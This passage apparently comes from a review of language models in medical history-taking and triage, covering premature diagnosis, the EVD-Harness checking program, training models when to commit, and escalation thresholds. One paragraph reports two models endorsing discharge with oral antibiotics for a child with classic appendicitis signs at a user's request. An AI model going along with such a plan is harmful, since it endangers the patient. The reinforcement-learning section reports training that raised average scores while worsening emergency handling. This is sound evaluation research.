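| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The cautious prompt helped every model on every test, but the models still often wrongly committed to an answer. Results on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools, were almost the same as on MedQA. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but became less accurate on the intact ones, where the other four models lost only about one point.

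Removing the correct option from a question is an odd way to test whether a model waits for evidence, because the question still contains all the facts of the case. A model that picks the nearest remaining option may be able to name the right diagnosis if asked. The HealthBench conversations are closer to a consultation. In 181 of them, the patient had given too little information but nothing suggested danger. In another 180, information was missing and the problem might be urgent. A further 250 already contained enough information, so a direct answer was correct. Leaving out those 250 raises the average rate of wrong commitment with the basic prompt from 30% to about 42%.

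When information was missing, the models answered too readily in an average of 81% of the low-risk conversations and 19% of the possibly urgent ones. The scoring explains part of this gap. A low-risk reply failed if it answered without seeking clarification, whereas a possibly urgent one failed if it gave advice without appropriate escalation. Answering directly also followed the basic prompt, which asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response".

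For open-ended replies, the cautious prompt told the models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. It did not tell them to ask questions, which a history-taking system would need to do. On the possibly urgent conversations, failures fell from 19.6% to 6.1% for Grok 3 and from 12.3% to 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. With either prompt, the models asked for clarification or escalated in about 3.5% of the conversations that needed neither, so the cautious prompt did not make them more evasive.

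A user's instruction can override caution in the prompt. In one provocative message, the user described a five-year-old with fever, sharp pain in the lower right of the belly and three classic signs of appendicitis, then asked for discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a follow-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

The main results use scores from GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same replies, and its scores mostly matched. This supports the broad pattern, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

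### EVD-Harness: checking a diagnosis before releasing it

The team that built MedEVM went further and stopped letting the model decide when to answer. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVD-Harness, a program that runs an unmodified language model and releases a diagnosis only after checking it. Accuracy rose sharply when the same researchers used the known sufficiency point to block early answers, but EVD-Harness has to work without that information.

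It relies on a reference collection that the researchers prepared in advance from published case reports, excluding those used in MedEVM and other benchmarks. For diseases that doctors confuse, an entry records their shared features and the finding that distinguishes them. An entry for the man with the fungus ball in his ear might pair that diagnosis with ordinary fluid behind the eardrum, and list fungal threads seen under a microscope as the distinguishing finding.

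Each time a new evidence item arrives, the program goes through these steps:

1. It adds the item to a complete record of the patient's evidence.
2. It searches the reference collection for entries that separate the diagnoses still in contention.
3. The model reads the record, the retrieved entries, the list of candidates and its own last two actions. It then proposes a diagnosis or waits.
4. If there is a proposal, the same model reviews it in a fresh context. The review explains which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, names any missing information that could change the choice, and quotes the patient evidence it relies on.
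5. The program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the record. If one doesn't, the model gets a single chance to correct its references.
6. The program releases the diagnosis if the review accepted it, found no gap that matters and gave at least one quotation, all of them genuine. Otherwise, it waits for the next item.

The citation check catches invented evidence. It can't tell whether a genuine quotation supports the diagnosis, which depends on the review in step 4.

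The next table compares each model alone with the same model inside EVD-Harness on MedEVM cases, in percent. Unanswered cases count as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered too early | No answer | Outcome changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 37.4 → 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 | 33.0 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 | 28.5 → 4.5 |
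| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 | 32.1 → 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 | 44.5 → 2.9 |

Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points. The program also made the models harder to mislead. In cases with a strong misleading finding, Qwen3.8-27B gave the wrong diagnosis suggested by that finding, before the correcting evidence arrived, 54.4% of the time without the program and 11.0% with it.

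Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, mainly because the program reduced how often it failed to give any answer. It rarely answered too early in either condition. In the earlier check on 200 cases, changing the format of the conversation alone doubled its accuracy to 75.0%, and the reference collection and the review then added 11.5 points. These medical parts of the program therefore account for less than a quarter of Claude's improvement. For the other four models, the same format change lowered accuracy slightly, and the collection and review added between 16.5 and 25.5 points.

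Feng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on the same 200 cases (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Full program | Without review | Without reference collection | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 | 46.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |

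The reference collection mattered more than the review for every model except Claude, for which they mattered equally. The collection's content mattered too. Qwen3.8-27B gave early wrong answers in 26.0% of cases with no pages and 12.5% with randomly chosen rather than relevant pages, but its accuracy rose by only one point. Most of the early mistakes it avoided must have become later mistakes or missing answers, so delaying a model's answer is of little use if it still doesn't know which finding to look for.

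Review can also lower performance when the model already has all the evidence. On full-case questions from DiagnosisArena, all five models scored 2 to 8 points lower with the review than without it, probably because it blocked some correct diagnoses.

These results come from the team's own benchmark, where the candidates and the order of evidence are fixed. No patient has used the program. The same model acts as proposer and reviewer, so the reviewer may repeat the error it is supposed to catch.

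### Training a model when to commit

A model can be trained to decide when to wait for more evidence. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to follow a conversation between clinicians and a patient without asking questions. After every two utterances, it either names a diagnosis, which it can change later, or defers.

Recorded conversations include a final diagnosis but no label for when it became justified, so the researchers had to estimate that point. They skipped the opening of each conversation, where a right answer is often a guess. They then looked for the earliest point at which a diagnostic model was right in at least six of eight attempts and stayed that reliable to the end. DoC learned to defer the diagnosis before this point and give it afterward. This standard is looser than MedEVM's sufficiency point because a model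 can predict a diagnosis reliably while other explanations remain possible.

A second stage of training scored whole conversations. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4.5, and never answering cost 1.5. If p is the probability of being right, answering beats never answering on this score when

p − 4.5 × (1 − p) > −1.5

which holds once p exceeds about 55%. Other parts of the score penalised delay, guesses in the opening, and wrong or withdrawn diagnoses after the first commitment.

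On 60 transcribed simulations of ambulance calls, DoC's first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of cases and came, on average, about a fifth of the way through. The same small model without training was right in 10.6%. Claude Opus 5 reached 82.8% and GPT-6 Sol 75.0%, both with extended reasoning switched off. On 69 history-taking conversations from medical examinations, DoC scored 51.2%, Claude 53.6% and GPT-6 Sol 48.8%. Training therefore brought a small model close to much larger ones, but about half of its first diagnoses in the history-taking conversations were wrong.

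An emergency medical technician then read the ambulance transcripts in the same instalments. The technician's first diagnoses were right less often than DoC's (68.3%), but the technician's final diagnoses were right more often, at 90% against 80%. After seeing the correct answers, the technician rated DoC's behaviour as helpful in 35 conversations, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. Fewer than half of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings gave a wrong diagnosis as the main reason. The rest cited bad timing, failure to commit to a diagnosis, or changing the diagnosis. The ratings are weak evidence because they come from one person who knew the answers, but potential harm in a third of conversations is a lot for a system with respectable accuracy.

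Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRT* that ordinary fine-tuning made a model more likely to stop asking questions as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. They therefore trained it on pairs of simulated conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer. Each pair had one conversation labelled "stop", because the last answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and one labelled "continue", because it did not. On 102 test conversations, a model trained on such pairs made the right choice 84.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% before training. Adding written reasons lowered accuracy to 66.3%, but the researchers still preferred the version with reasons because it behaved more steadily over whole conversations.

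The training reward matters at least as much. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three artificial tasks in which a small medical model asks about findings and then chooses an action. Its score was the value of the action minus 0.03 for each question. In the diagnostic task, training on this score raised the average result from 0.251 to 0.285, but the result on high-risk cases dropped from 0.160 to 0.098. The number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8, while the ideal strategy, which the researchers could calculate exactly, asks 3.9. In one simulated emergency, the trained model most often asked a single question and then admitted the patient to hospital, although the patient needed emergency treatment.

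Extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty raised the average further, to 0.313, and brought the high-risk result back to 0.157. The amount of credit had to be set carefully. In a task about blood-thinner doses, the ideal was about 2.8 questions per case, but a small credit led to 1.2 and a large one to 4.1.

The diagnostic test contained only two high-risk cases, so its high-risk scores are very weak evidence. However, a prescription-renewal task with seven such cases gave a similar result. Further training raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut the high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032. Because emergencies are rare, a model can handle them worse and still improve its average.

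### When waiting is the wrong choice

EVD-Harness can release a diagnosis or wait, and neither response sends a patient to hospital. Many MedEVM cases depend on a biopsy or another advanced test, which a real patient would get hours or days after the first warning sign. A patient who has just described a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care before anyone knows whether the cause is a bleed.

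Deciding whether to escalate, meaning to send someone to more urgent care, requires a probability of danger and a view of what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the patient has a condition needing emergency care. Escalating is a mistake with probability 1 − p and then costs C_over, the cost of over-triage. Not escalating is a mistake with probability p and costs C_under, the cost of under-triage. Escalation has the lower expected cost when p × C_under is greater than (1 − p) × C_over, which rearranges to

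p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

This is a form of the threshold model that Pauker and Kassirer devised for treatment decisions. *The threshold model revisited* describes the threshold as the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. The formula can also be used to infer a person's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He therefore treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

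If under-triage is 100 times as harmful as over-triage, the threshold for escalating is a 1/101 chance of danger, or about 1%. A patient with a 10% chance of danger is far above it. If an unnecessary emergency visit counts as one unit of harm, escalating this patient causes 0.9 units on average and not escalating causes 10.

More questions would rarely change that decision. An answer would need a likelihood ratio of about 1/11 to bring the probability from 10% down to the threshold. An answer that halved the odds of danger would leave the probability at about 5%, and the patient should still go. A system can keep asking questions while the patient arranges to leave, since the answers may help the doctors, but there is no reason to delay the advice.

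The probability in the formula is the combined chance of all the dangerous conditions. Suppose the young woman with pain in the lower right of her belly has an 85% chance of a kidney stone, 6% of a pregnancy outside the womb, 5% of appendicitis and 4% of a twisted ovary. Advice based only on the most likely diagnosis, the stone, would miss the 15% chance that she has one of the three dangerous conditions.

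#### How doctors set the threshold

The 100 to 1 ratio is only an example, but chest pain shows how much risk doctors accept in practice. According to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, most emergency physicians accept missing fewer than 1% of major cardiac events. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis that put the acceptable rate at 2%, because further tests can themselves cause harm. A miss rate is an average over the patients sent home, so it differs from a threshold for one patient, but both depend on the same trade-off.

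*Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports a survey of about 300 general practitioners, most of whom would accept up to 50 unnecessary referrals for each patient with an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one). If that limit applies to the lowest-risk patients they would refer, they consider one missed case as bad as 50 unnecessary referrals, and their threshold for referral is about a 2% risk of the syndrome. If they meant an average over all referrals, their threshold is lower. A threshold near 1% is therefore strict but not far from what these doctors want.

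A low threshold protects patients only if the model estimates the probability of danger well. If a model puts the danger at 0.5% when the true figure is 3%, the rule sends the patient home. Models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in several earlier tests, including AMIE's. Over-triage also does more harm when emergency departments are full, and a chatbot with millions of users could help to fill them.

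### Design choices for history-taking and triage

#### Judge urgency separately from the diagnosis

A system can estimate the chance of danger after every message and give urgent advice as soon as that chance crosses a threshold, even if the diagnosis is still very uncertain. The case for this is an inference, mainly from the cost argument above. Handler and colleagues provide some experimental support. When their prompt told the model both to escalate and to admit uncertainty, failures on possibly urgent questions fell. They did not test a separate urgency check.

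Hospitals already assess urgency before taking a detailed history. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 patients with chest pain at a Stockholm emergency department, using a rule-based program that takes a history on a tablet. Staff had already judged each patient's urgency and checked the heart tracing, and the study included only stable patients whose first tests showed no need for immediate care. The program took a median of 23 minutes to collect enough information for one common risk score, which would be a dangerous delay for someone having a heart attack.

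Two of the four risk scores that Brandberg and colleagues calculated met the 1% standard when the history, heart tracing and blood tests were combined. They missed 4 of 416 and 2 of 286 patients rated as low risk. The 95% intervals for both rates extend to about 2.5%, so even a study this large can't confirm that the true rates are below 1%. The study also did not compare different orders of steps, and the treating doctors never saw the program's results.

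When someone uses a chatbot at home, there is no nurse or heart tracing, so the chatbot has to judge urgency from what the person types. It should give a warning as soon as those messages justify one, because the person may close the chat before sending more information, whereas a benchmark always supplies the next item.

#### Label early diagnoses as provisional

In MINT, nearly a quarter of GPT-5-mini's first answers were wrong, and the model later corrected most of them. DoC also allows a diagnosis to change. These experiments support leaving the answer open to new evidence. They don't show whether people treat a diagnosis as provisional when a chatbot tells them it is, which still needs to be tested with users.

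A useful label would probably name the fact that could overturn the diagnosis. The Oxford participant who heard that a headache might be a migraine needed to know that a sudden onset would make it an emergency. It would be better still for the system to ask about the onset. Hearing possible diagnoses early can also distress patients, as when AMIE listed cancer and the patient became anxious. A system may do better to share some possibilities only with the doctor.

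#### Re-read the whole record before concluding

This choice has the best experimental support. When Feng and colleagues kept all the patient evidence in view but showed the models only their last two actions, accuracy rose by 4 points in four models and by 9 in Claude Opus 4.8. In Laban and colleagues' non-medical tasks, a final message restating all the information recovered about half the accuracy GPT-4o had lost in conversation.

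When Li and colleagues blanked out a model's earlier replies in ordinary tasks, some right answers became wrong, so leaving its earlier guesses out of the record could introduce errors, even though it seems sensible. A developer could run the final reading both with and without the earlier replies, and treat a disagreement as a reason to ask another question or call a clinician. The record should also distinguish a symptom the patient denied from one that nobody asked about, though both of these suggestions are inferences.

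#### Test the same case in several orders

Reordering the evidence in a case tests whether a model's answer depends on the order, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. The MedEVM results support using this test. Fewer outcomes changed inside EVD-Harness, which shows that changing the system around a model can make its answers far more stable. Testers should also repeat each case in its original order and with an irrelevant remark added, because some models change their answers for no medical reason.

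A model's results can be stable without being accurate. In EVD-Harness, Qwen3.8-27B's outcome changed in only 1.8% of reorderings, but about a quarter of its cases ended without the right diagnosis.

For triage, the test should vary whether the warning sign appears early, midway or late in the history, and count the messages between the sign and the advice to seek emergency care. This measure is an inference from the argument about the harm of delay. A system could reach the right diagnosis in every order and still fail on this measure if it waits for the full history before telling the patient to seek emergency care.
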